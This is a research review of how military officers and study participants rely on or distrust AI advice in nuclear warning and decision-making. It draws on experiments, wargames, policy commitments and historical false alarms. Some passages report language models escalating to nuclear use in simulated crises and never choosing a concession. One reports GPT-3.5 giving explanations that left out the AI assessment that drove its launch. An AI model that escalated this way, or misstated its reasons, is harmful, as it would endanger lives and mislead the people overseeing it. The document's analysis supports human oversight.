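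For a warning officer, the AI's effect on participants' risk estimates matters more than the launches, and it is the part of the result most likely to carry over to a warning center. An officer at NORAD reports a level of confidence and does not order a strike, whereas Tao's participants in effect played the warning crew, the adviser and the president at once. The reliable AI significantly raised participants' own estimates of the risk, even though they could see all the data behind its assessment.

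The sample is a serious limitation. By their own account, 68% of participants had no significant relevant expertise. Only 9%, about ten people, had a military affiliation, and only 7% knew much about nuclear security.

The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human. Tao acknowledges that a credible human analyst might have swayed people just as much. If so, the participants were deferring to advice in general, and "automation bias" would be the wrong name. The West Point experiment included a human adviser for comparison, and the source of the advice made almost no difference.

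Tao thinks the effect in a real crisis could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because officers might have months or years of good experience with a system instead of four scenarios, and they would be under far more stress. It could be smaller because they might make more effort to check the advice when the stakes were real, and senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

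### What one failure changed

Participants who had seen one failure by the AI launched about as often as those who had no AI. Tao concludes that the failure "inoculated" them against automation bias and recommends training exercises that show operators different kinds of AI failure.

This result is promising, but the groups were too small to show that the failure removed the whole effect. The figures are consistent with a launch rate up to about 14 percentage points higher in the group that saw a failure than in the group without AI. The earlier failure also closely resembled the final test. In both, the AI raised an alarm when the indicators were calm, so participants may have learned to recognize that particular mistake. They might have done worse if the AI had failed in a new way, for example by reporting a low risk when the indicators pointed to an attack.

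Tao's test also could not show whether participants had become better at judging the AI's advice or had just lost trust in it, because anyone who ignored the AI would have done well in the final scenario. Some wariness is sensible toward a system that has been wrong one time in four, but a warning crew that stopped listening after a false alarm could miss a real attack. To tell the difference, Tao would have needed another scenario in which the AI's alarming assessment was correct.

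Tao ran the same survey on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI assessment, neither model launched in the final scenario. After a reliable record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the AI assessment and instead described the indicators themselves as dangerous.

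Using one AI system to check another could mislead a commander if the second system receives the first one's output. The second system may then repeat the same conclusion and give reasons that appear independent. Tao therefore recommends training the systems differently and running them in parallel, with neither receiving the other's output.

### Players who preferred human sources

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their responses to a scripted crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the exercise as part of a project for the US State Department. The players acted as national security advisers during a confrontation among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, they faced questions about adding AI to nuclear systems, merging its data into one stream, and using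 it for decision support and targeting. One round included attacks on the decision support system.

The players discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources. Wehsener and colleagues do not report the number of players or the size of this gap, which they suggest measuring in future research. Participants in the project as a whole included senior members of the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, along with leading AI researchers. Some may have had nuclear experience, but the report does not mention warning crews or nuclear planners.

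Some players argued that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt intelligence from human sources but don't know how far to trust an algorithm. They also expected that a machine could not explain its conclusions as a human source can. Several others replied that people may overestimate how accurate human sources are. This is a good objection, because preferring human sources would improve decisions only if they were at least as reliable as the AI.

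The players' distrust also depended on the task. They had few objections to "CasX," a fictional algorithm for reducing casualties, but "DialY," which analyzed the risk of escalation, was much more controversial. A planner might likewise accept an AI estimate of civilian deaths with little resistance.

Some players were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to test it, but not to use it. That distinction may be hard to maintain. Tao's participants could read the indicators for themselves, but the AI's figure still changed their estimates. A warning officer who had decided to ignore an AI score could still be influenced by seeing it. To test a system safely in a crisis, a command would probably have to record its output where the people on duty could not see it.

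### Experts and an AI weapon

*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, tested whether an AI system's accuracy changes how experts use it. Teams of people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds advised the US president during a simulated standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The US fleet had a new AI defense system that could select targets and fire by itself or leave the decision to fire to a person.

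The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70–85% of tests, and told others 95–99%. They also varied the crew's training, from basic instruction to extensive practice in conditions like those of the crisis. The teams then recommended rules for using the system. In the second half of the game, every team learned that the system had opened fire and killed members of China's maritime militia, and had to recommend a response.

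China's behavior after the shooting had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The version of *Human vs. Machine* published in 2024, which covered 107 experts in 21 teams, reported a hint that accuracy mattered, but it was not statistically significant. The expanded version, with 214 experts in 48 teams, reports no such hint.

The less accurate system would misjudge 15 to 30 threats out of 100, compared with one to five for the better system. Officers in Lushenko's survey trusted more precise AI more, but the experts in this game apparently did not act on a similar difference. This may be another sign that people's attitudes to AI do not reliably predict how they use it. However, the two studies involved different people, and 48 teams may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

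The game is less informative about AI advice because the teams decided how much freedom to give a weapon and never received a recommendation from it. A nuclear command would face a similar choice when writing rules for warning software. If its leaders paid as little attention to test results as these teams did, they might give a mediocre system the same role as an excellent one.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games from early 2023 in which 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other did not. The groups did not differ significantly in how they approached the crisis, although the group without an estimate wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce the uncertainty. With so few players, the games could have detected only a large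 effect. The players also had no AI adviser, so the games provide little evidence about reliance on AI recommendations.

### Why people followed AI in one study and doubted it in another

The table compares the three studies in which the players' own side had an AI system.

| | North Korea experiment | 2023 tabletop exercise | Taiwan wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 113 people, mostly non-experts | Officials and AI specialists | 214 national security experts |
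| How they worked | Alone, within 105 seconds | In long discussions | In teams |
| What the AI did | Assessed the risk and advised a strike | Combined data and supported decisions and targeting | Selected targets and could fire on them |
| What they knew about its record | They had seen it succeed or fail | Very little | They read its test results |
| Result | More launches after a reliable record | More confidence in human sources | No detectable effect of accuracy |

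The AI's record is the best-supported explanation, because Tao deliberately varied it. People who had seen the AI fail behaved much like the skeptical players in the tabletop exercise, who had seen no run of successes and complained that they lacked full accuracy figures. The teams in the Taiwan game had such figures but did not noticeably respond to them. Watching a system succeed may affect people more than reading about its success rate.

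If so, a short run of successes could easily mislead them. A system that is right three times out of four has about a one in three chance of being right four times in a row. Warning crews would see a much longer record, but it would consist of test launches and other harmless events.

Expertise may also have made a difference. Wehsener and colleagues say that the AI researchers in their exercise knew which questions to ask, and that a group of decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. The policymakers in the exercise also distrusted the AI, but mainly because it was hard to understand. They did not notice when the technology was unrealistic. This kind of distrust could fade as officers got used to AI in their daily work, even if the software became no more reliable.

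Players in the tabletop exercise could hear one another's doubts during group discussion, but Tao's participants had nobody to tell them that the indicators looked calm. Discussion might therefore protect a warning team from a bad recommendation, provided its members form their own views first. It would probably help less in the president's conference, where Blair expects most advisers to stay silent unless the president asks their opinion.

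Participants in Tao's study had 105 seconds to review 25 indicators, estimate the risk and make a decision. That left about four seconds at most for each indicator, so a ready-made assessment would have been tempting. The time limit may have increased reliance, but it cannot explain the differences between the groups, because they all had the same limit. To test its effect, Tao would have had to give some participants longer.

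Tao counted decisions, whereas Wehsener and colleagues reported what players said about their confidence in each source. Their tabletop exercise is therefore better evidence about trust than about reliance.

### What an AI might advise

The danger of relying on AI depends partly on what the AI recommends. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when a deadline made defeat final. An adviser that behaved this way could become more aggressive just as officers had less time to question it. But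 Payne's games had no human players, so they did not test whether anyone would follow such advice. The design of the games may also have caused the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found in a few runs of their own game that AI players avoided war until one side received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. If that explanation is right, officers would need to know what objective the AI's designers or operators had given it.

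### How much simulations can show

*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) argues for studying this question with experimental wargames. Players in a wargame have to act on incomplete information and live with the consequences of their earlier moves, which a survey cannot easily reproduce. Researchers can run a simplified game many times and change one feature, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. Rautenbach cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

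Proud Prophet shows that a game can change minds, but it doesn't show that games predict what people would do in a war. League and Dawson, analysts at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, think most wargames fall short as experiments. They find that games presented as analytical usually have too few runs and too little control over other influences. Games also encourage players to act, when real leaders might prefer to wait. This could be one reason three of the 34 people in Tao's group without AI launched a nuclear strike despite fairly calm indicators.

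A general bias toward action would affect all of Tao's groups, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the launch rates. The results do not show that 31% of officers would follow a bad recommendation to launch.

None of these studies combines groups of experts, AI advice and an experimental design. Tao measured reliance on AI advice, but mostly among non-experts who worked alone. The Taiwan game had experts and an experimental design, but no AI adviser. The 2023 tabletop exercise had experts and AI advice but, as Rautenbach notes, was not strictly an experiment. In April 2025 the same institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, held a workshop for more than 60 officials and experts. The workshop's scenarios, in *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, include overreliance on AI as a topic for discussion but were not designed to measure it.

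Researchers could run far more games with AI players than with people, but this would be risky for research on reliance. When Lamparth and colleagues had language models simulate the human teams in the Taiwan game, the AI system's accuracy affected the models' choices but had no detectable effect on the experts'. Researchers who used only the models would have concluded that experts pay attention to accuracy.

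No public experiment appears to test how serving nuclear-force officers respond to AI advice. Nuclear commands may have run such tests in secret. If they have not, Tao's design would be a quick way to start, since its five scenarios together take less than nine minutes. With about 50 officers per group, researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Tao found. They would need to add a group with a human adviser and a scenario in which the AI's warning is correct.

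## How do doctrine and procedure shape reliance?

Officers on duty have limited freedom in how they respond to a warning or recommendation. Orders specify who must approve an action, checklists specify what evidence officers need first, and superiors decide who answers for a mistake. As a result, an officer may follow a system more or less closely than their own opinion of it would suggest.

### What promises of human control cover

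Nuclear-armed states have promised several times to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the final decision, while others also cover the advice that informs it.

| Commitment | What it asks for | Final decision | Advice beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes | Yes, but it does not mention AI |
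| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Training that helps users of military AI avoid automation bias | No nuclear clause | Yes, for military AI in general |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
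| US defense authorization act, section 1638, 2024 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | Mainly its execution | Not explicitly |
| US–China understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Not named, but presumably | No |

A promise of human control over actions "informing" a nuclear decision covers warning officers and planners as well as the president. According to Shanahan, this wording was in the original draft of the Political Declaration, a US-led statement on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The final version did keep a clause on automation bias, so the states that endorsed it recognized over-reliance on military AI as a problem without promising anything about AI advice in nuclear decisions.

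Similar wording appeared again in September 2024 at a summit in Seoul that involved nearly 100 countries. The resulting document was not legally binding, and China did not sign it, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

American law is narrower than some descriptions of it. The text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." Read literally, this wording protects the steps that follow a presidential decision. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it more broadly as keeping human judgment over the decision itself. Section 1638 also presents early warning and planning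 as opportunities for AI. A lawyer could argue that unreliable warning software compromises nuclear safeguards, but the safeguards listed in the section do not include the quality of advice.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with a stricter rule, which would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Some of its general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI could affect reliance more than the nuclear ban. They would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. If these rules applied to nuclear planning software, investigators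 could at least see what it had recommended and why.

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the principle "a good place to start" and said that neither country had been about to hand control to AI (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). The promise was therefore easy to make and required no change in how either country's officers used software.

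The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader but vaguer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). His remarks would cover conventional strikes as well as nuclear ones, but he spoke only of involvement, which is weaker than control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

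An earlier summit in September produced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists no item on human control of nuclear weapons. The incident channel might help if one country's software misread the other's military exercise, but only if an officer doubted the software in time to use the channel.

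Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. The commander of Strategic Command could then at least ask how the staff had checked the assessment. The staff might not have a good answer, and the rule would be hard to enforce if an intelligence agency had used AI several steps earlier and passed on only its conclusion.

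### Procedures that act on reliance

Working procedures affect reliance more directly than diplomatic promises do. The best-known procedure in nuclear warning is dual phenomenology, or confirmation by two kinds of sensor, in practice infrared satellites and ground radars. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite, but it does not produce a radar track of an approaching warhead.

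The procedure of checking satellite warnings against radar limits the effect of officers' distrust as well as their trust, because an officer who distrusts the satellite's software still has to take a matching radar track seriously. But low-flying cruise missiles may escape both kinds of sensor, and an attacker might destroy the radars first. Officers would then have to judge the attack with less evidence than the procedure assumes.

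AI could weaken the procedure without anyone changing it. Suppose that software combines satellite and radar data into a single score of 70%. Both sensors may have made uncertain detections, or the satellite may have made a nearly certain one while the radar detected nothing. An officer should be far more concerned about a false alarm in the second case, but couldn't tell the two cases apart from the score alone. The procedure keeps its value only if officers can still see each sensor's results separately.

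Assessment conferences provide a different kind of check. Around 1980, US warning centers used three levels of telephone conference. Staff opened a missile display conference to discuss an unclear signal, a threat assessment conference if the danger seemed more serious, and a missile attack conference, which would include the president, if they believed an attack was under way. Participants could compare what they saw on different displays. If every center received the same AI assessment, however, they might agree only because they had read the same output.

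The two-person rule requires two people to act together to carry out certain tasks with nuclear weapons, such as launching a missile. This makes it much harder for one person to launch without authority, but it doesn't protect against a false warning, because launch crews check only the order. Warning centers could adopt a similar rule and have one officer judge the sensor data without seeing the AI's assessment.

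### How launch under attack shortens checking

Launch under attack means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States keeps this option mainly because an attacker could destroy its land-based missiles in their silos. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the country does not rely on launch under attack for a credible response, since enough of its forces, especially submarines, should survive a first strike. But as long as the option exists, officers have to prepare for a president who might want to use it.

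The option limits the time for checking. On Blair's unofficial timetable, the radars confirm an attack between minutes 10 and 15, and the order has to go out by about minute 20. If the president waited to hear a recommendation until the radars had confirmed the attack, five to ten minutes would remain for the briefing and the decision. Another five minutes spent resolving a disagreement between the software and a radar crew could use up the remaining time.

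A president who had ruled out launch under attack could wait for radar data, for a second opinion or even for the first explosions. Waiting could mean losing the land-based missiles in a real attack, which is why defenders of launch under attack want to keep the option. But officers who have to preserve that option have less time to question an AI system's advice.

### Deference without bias

A procedure can require officers to follow a system they doubt. For example, a warning officer might correctly conclude from base rates that an AI flag means a 9% chance of attack. If the checklist requires a report of medium confidence whenever the software raises a flag and the satellite is working normally, the officer still makes that report, and staff alert the president.

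An officer who is only following the checklist may appear to show automation bias. The checklist's writers decided in advance that missing an attack would be worse than calling an unnecessary conference, which may be sensible.

The people on the call may take "medium confidence" in the report as an experienced officer's judgment, when it only means that the software raised a flag. They might then count the software and the officer as two sources that agree. To prevent this, the procedure could have the officer report the software's result separately from their own assessment.

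Procedures can also hide excessive trust. An officer who would act on the AI's advice alone looks careful if the checklist also requires a radar track. A command that looked only at how closely its officers followed AI advice could therefore overestimate or underestimate their trust in it.

### Patriot and Vincennes

Writers often use two air defense cases to illustrate opposite mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq War shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The official inquiries give stronger support to the common claim that the Patriot crews trusted incorrect computer output than to the claim that the Vincennes crew overrode correct output.

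| | Tornado, March 2003 | F/A-18, April 2003 | Iran Air 655, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 2 | 1 | 290 |
| Operating mode | The crew approved the launch | Accounts differ | The captain authorized the launch |
| Training and doctrine | React quickly and trust the system | As for the Tornado | Preparation mainly for large raids by Soviet forces |
| What the system showed | A missile attacking the radar | A ballistic missile | A climbing aircraft with a civilian identification code |
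| What the crew believed | The system's classification | An incoming missile, at least as a possibility | A descending F-14 fighter |

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path met a broad set of criteria. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense because the track met the criteria for an attack on their own position.

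The Patriot crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and their battery lacked its normal links to headquarters, which might have told them more about the aircraft. The unquestioning trust that Horowitz and colleagues describe among Patriot crews was probably part of the cause, but even a skeptical crew would have had little evidence against the system's classification, and procedure would still have allowed them to fire.

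The failed query was meant to be an independent check, but it could only confirm that an aircraft was friendly. The lack of a reply did not show that the aircraft was hostile, and the British investigators thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Under time pressure, the silence still counted in favor of firing. A nuclear procedure would have the same flaw if it treated the lack of contradicting evidence as support for an AI warning, for example when a radar had not yet had time to detect the missile.

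Accounts of the F/A-18 case conflict over how much control people kept. Horowitz and colleagues write that humans retained the final authority to fire in both Patriot cases. But *Army of None* (2018), by Scharre, who co-wrote that paper, reports that the battery fired although the crew had not decided to attack. The battery had been tracking what seemed to be a ballistic missile when it received an order to make its launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready. If this account is right, people had authority over the launch in principle but did not knowingly use it.

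In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and faulted the identification equipment, the poor links between units, and an operating approach that relied heavily on automation because its designers had expected large missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. A system that mistook just one flight in 1,000 for a missile would have reported about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Doctrine designed for large missile attacks therefore called for more trust in Patriot's classifications than was warranted in Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

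The Navy's 1988 inquiry into the Vincennes, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The data showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship and had transmitted a military code linked to F-14s. That code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. An operator had left the equipment that read the codes pointed there after the airliner took off.

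Aegis measured the airliner's flight correctly, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner or advise the captain to hold fire, so he had no such recommendation to override. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied largely on what his crew told him. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, which operators had to read from smaller displays. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had probably led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously, which the team called "scenario fulfillment."

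*Wired for War* (Singer, 2009) gives the opposite account, in which nobody dared to challenge the computer after Aegis had marked the airliner as an assumed enemy. The inquiry doesn't support this either, since the data in the system contradicted what the crew believed. *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) adds a possible technical cause. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old number for a distant aircraft, so someone who looked up the old number might have seen a plane that really was descending. This could explain part of the confusion, but not the false military code.

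The case is therefore better evidence that correct information can fail to reach the person who decides than it is of automation bias or algorithm aversion. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby American frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. On the Vincennes, an officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but this did not change the captain's decision. The Vincennes captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, about as long as a nuclear warning team has for its first report.

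### Three nuclear false alarms

Officers in nuclear warning centers have rejected false alarms of several kinds. The table covers three well-known cases.

| Date | What the machines reported | What people checked | Why they doubted it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Satellites and radars | The sensors had detected no attack | Test data had entered the live warning system |
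| June 3, 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | The sensors and other command centers | The numbers made no sense and the displays disagreed | A faulty computer chip |
| September 26, 1983 | Five American missiles | Visual observations from the satellite system | A real attack would probably involve far more missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds |

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the two American cases in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), and the agency now called the Government Accountability Office followed with *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In 1979, displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (the predecessor of Strategic Command) and the Pentagon all showed a realistic attack because they had all received the same test data.

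NORAD's staff resolved the alarm in about six minutes by bypassing the computer that combined the data and contacting the sensor sites directly. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, so the fault was in the system that presented their data. That probably makes the incident the most useful precedent for AI that merges sensor data. If the staff had had no access to the original data, the agreement among the displays would have looked like strong confirmation of an attack.

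The 1980 fault was easier to spot because displays at different command posts showed different missile totals, which rose and fell in ways that no attack would explain. The system continually sent messages reporting zero detected missiles to confirm that the lines were working, and the faulty chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. A language model could be harder to doubt because it might turn the same bad numbers into a coherent description of an attack.

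The forces prepared despite their doubts. In 1979, fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Officers relied on the warnings enough to take reversible steps while they kept checking. This was a reasonable compromise, but such preparations are risky because the other side may see them and respond.

Robert Gates, a former CIA director, tells the best-known story from these alarms in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). In his account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night about 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. In a third, just before he would have woken the president, he learned that it was a false alarm. Writers have since dated the story to both 1979 and 1980. The official reports are more reliable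 than these later retellings on how officers checked the alarms.

The evidence on Petrov's case is even weaker, because most of what is public comes from interviews he gave in the 1990s and later. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren sounding and a red screen flashing the word "launch." Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning besides his gut feeling. He thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, he knew the warning system was new and imperfect, and the staff who watched the satellites' images could not see a launch. When he made his report, it was too early for Soviet ground radars to detect real missiles, so the lack of a radar detection was not evidence of a false alarm.

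Petrov's job was to inform his superiors, and he had no authority to launch missiles. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983? It's complicated* (2022) that Soviet leaders would have looked for more evidence before they launched. The evidence therefore does not fully support the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he did something valuable by removing one source of pressure on those leaders during a very tense year. It is also unclear how well calibrated his trust was, because a general suspicion of the new system would have led him to the same correct answer that night.

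### Why survived alarms can mislead

These cases show that officers can reject a false alarm, but they don't establish that human judgment does so reliably. Every alarm of a major attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record. The cases therefore cannot show whether the same officers would have recognized a real attack.

The sample also excludes the worst possible outcome, a full nuclear exchange caused by an officer's mistake, because few people would have survived to study it. Public accounts favor dramatic, memorable incidents and omit any that governments have kept secret.

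Even a long run of successes can be consistent with an unacceptable error rate. Hart and Goldwater reported about 150 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. If officers had a 2% chance of mishandling each one, they would still have handled all 150 correctly about one time in 20. The record is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to roughly 2%, which would be intolerable at 100 alarms a year. The true rate was probably much lower, since a single mistake would not have caused a launch by itself, but the count is not enough to establish that.

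The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns have the opposite selection bias. Investigators studied them because people died, and nobody held a comparable inquiry each time a crew correctly held its fire or correctly trusted the system. Together, the shootdowns and the false alarms help identify how reliance can go wrong and which checks can help, but they cannot establish whether people or machines make more mistakes.

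### Rank, blame and the pressure to adopt AI

An officer who doubts a system also has to be willing to say so. Petrov later suggested that his engineering background had helped him, and that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. He was guessing about his colleagues, but the guess is plausible because an engineer who knows how a system can fail can give a superior a technical reason for doubting it, while another officer may have only a feeling that something is wrong.

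Senior officers have more authority to reject a system's advice, but overriding it is not necessarily easier for them because they are usually further from the original data. The Vincennes' captain could have stopped the launch, but he depended on junior sailors for the aircraft's altitude. The commander of Strategic Command would be in a similar position with an AI assessment that had passed through several levels of staff. A junior warning officer could know that the software was unreliable in certain conditions but hesitate to interrupt a conference of generals.

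Fear of blame can make officers more or less willing to fire, depending on the last disaster. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had failed to defend the ship, and the Navy reprimanded the captain and removed him from command. The Vincennes entered the same waters a year later. Its captain would have known what had happened to the captain of the Stark, though nobody can measure how much this influenced him. He received no punishment for shooting down the airliner, and the two outcomes gave other captains a reason to fire when in doubt.

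Nuclear warning officers may have more incentive to pass on an AI alert than to suppress it. An officer who passes on a false alert can point to the software and the checklist, but would have no such defense for suppressing a real one. Officers who are right to doubt an alert may also get little credit. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm.

AI can also make responsibility less clear. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that leaders who see AI as capable of human-like judgment may treat it as responsible for the outcome, which lets them "off the moral hook." Annett and Giordano expect greater autonomy to spread authority among designers, commanders and operators, making it harder to say who made a decision. In testimony that Shanahan quotes, Cotton gave the standard reply, promising that AI would remain subordinate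 to "the authority and accountability vested in humans." Under that promise, humans in general remain accountable, but an officer still needs to know whether the command will punish a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

Experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Students accountable for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not benefit in the same way. This may help explain why a general reminder of responsibility had no effect in the personnel selection study that Romeo and Conti reviewed. The students were not officers and risked nothing serious. Still, a command that judges warning crews mainly by how fast they report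 should not expect them to check AI carefully.

Pressure to adopt AI quickly could affect how often officers override it, because systems may reach them without enough testing. Annett and Giordano note that new software takes extra time at first, because users have to verify that it works in real conditions. A command that bought the software to save time will be tempted to skip this step. The Senate committee's draft would require realistic testing of military AI but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The Pentagon's proposed budget would cut funding for the office in charge of that testing by two-thirds. If the office lacks the staff to run the tests, officers might wrongly assume that a fielded system has passed them.

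Erskine and Miller think the perceived race between states to develop military AI makes it more tempting to hand over responsibility. Horowitz and colleagues expect this pressure to be greatest in countries that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike, since they have the most to gain from faster warning. If so, officers in these countries may have the least freedom to question AI, and they would also have the least time to correct its mistakes.

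Support for this last influence comes mostly from argument. No study cited here compares how often officers override a system before and after their leaders push them to adopt it. Commanders who want AI quickly may also want it to be reliable. The proposed incident repository could supply some of the missing data if it recorded justified overrides as well as failures. It would also give a doubtful officer a list of earlier occasions when the same system had been wrong, which Petrov lacked.

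## Can training and interface design correct misplaced trust?

Training can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it rarely eliminates the problem and often helps only with the kind of failure they practiced handling. Interface design also has mixed results, because a feature meant to help users judge advice can make wrong advice more convincing. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public, who had far less practice at their tasks than nuclear crews have at theirs.

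### Why a little knowledge can be risky

Reliance on AI does not fall steadily as people learn more about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They ran the survey in 2022 and published the study in a journal in 2024. Participants did the same aircraft identification task that the West Point cadets later repeated, and could usually change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

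Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it, and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people will switch answers after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
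| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it. After learning a little, they may feel able to judge its advice before they know how it fails. They then learn its limits through further study.

However, switching did not always indicate automation bias, because some of the advice was right. Among participants who had done badly during practice, only about half of the switches by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% of the switches by those with the most. More AI background therefore seems to have helped weaker participants tell good advice from bad.

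The fall at the end of the curve is also less certain than the rise. The 16% for the combined index appears to be the prediction for a perfect score, but nobody scored above 0.9. At the highest scores achieved, the model's coefficients imply about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

The survey dates from 2022, before chatbots became widespread, so a person with average knowledge of AI then might count as a beginner today. The 2025 cadet data fit the curve loosely, since the cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often. But the index did not predict which individuals made errors. Kahn and colleagues tested only for a straight-line relationship, and such a test can miss a rise followed by a fall, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the curve.

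If the curve is right, a short introductory course could raise officers' confidence in AI faster than their ability to spot its mistakes. A briefing on test results could also affect officers unevenly. In the nine-country study, people with above-average trust in AI switched more often when the AI was described as extensively tested, but this made less difference to those with lower trust.

### Teaching people how a system fails

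Teaching people about automation bias seems to work better than ordering them to check. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and map were always right.

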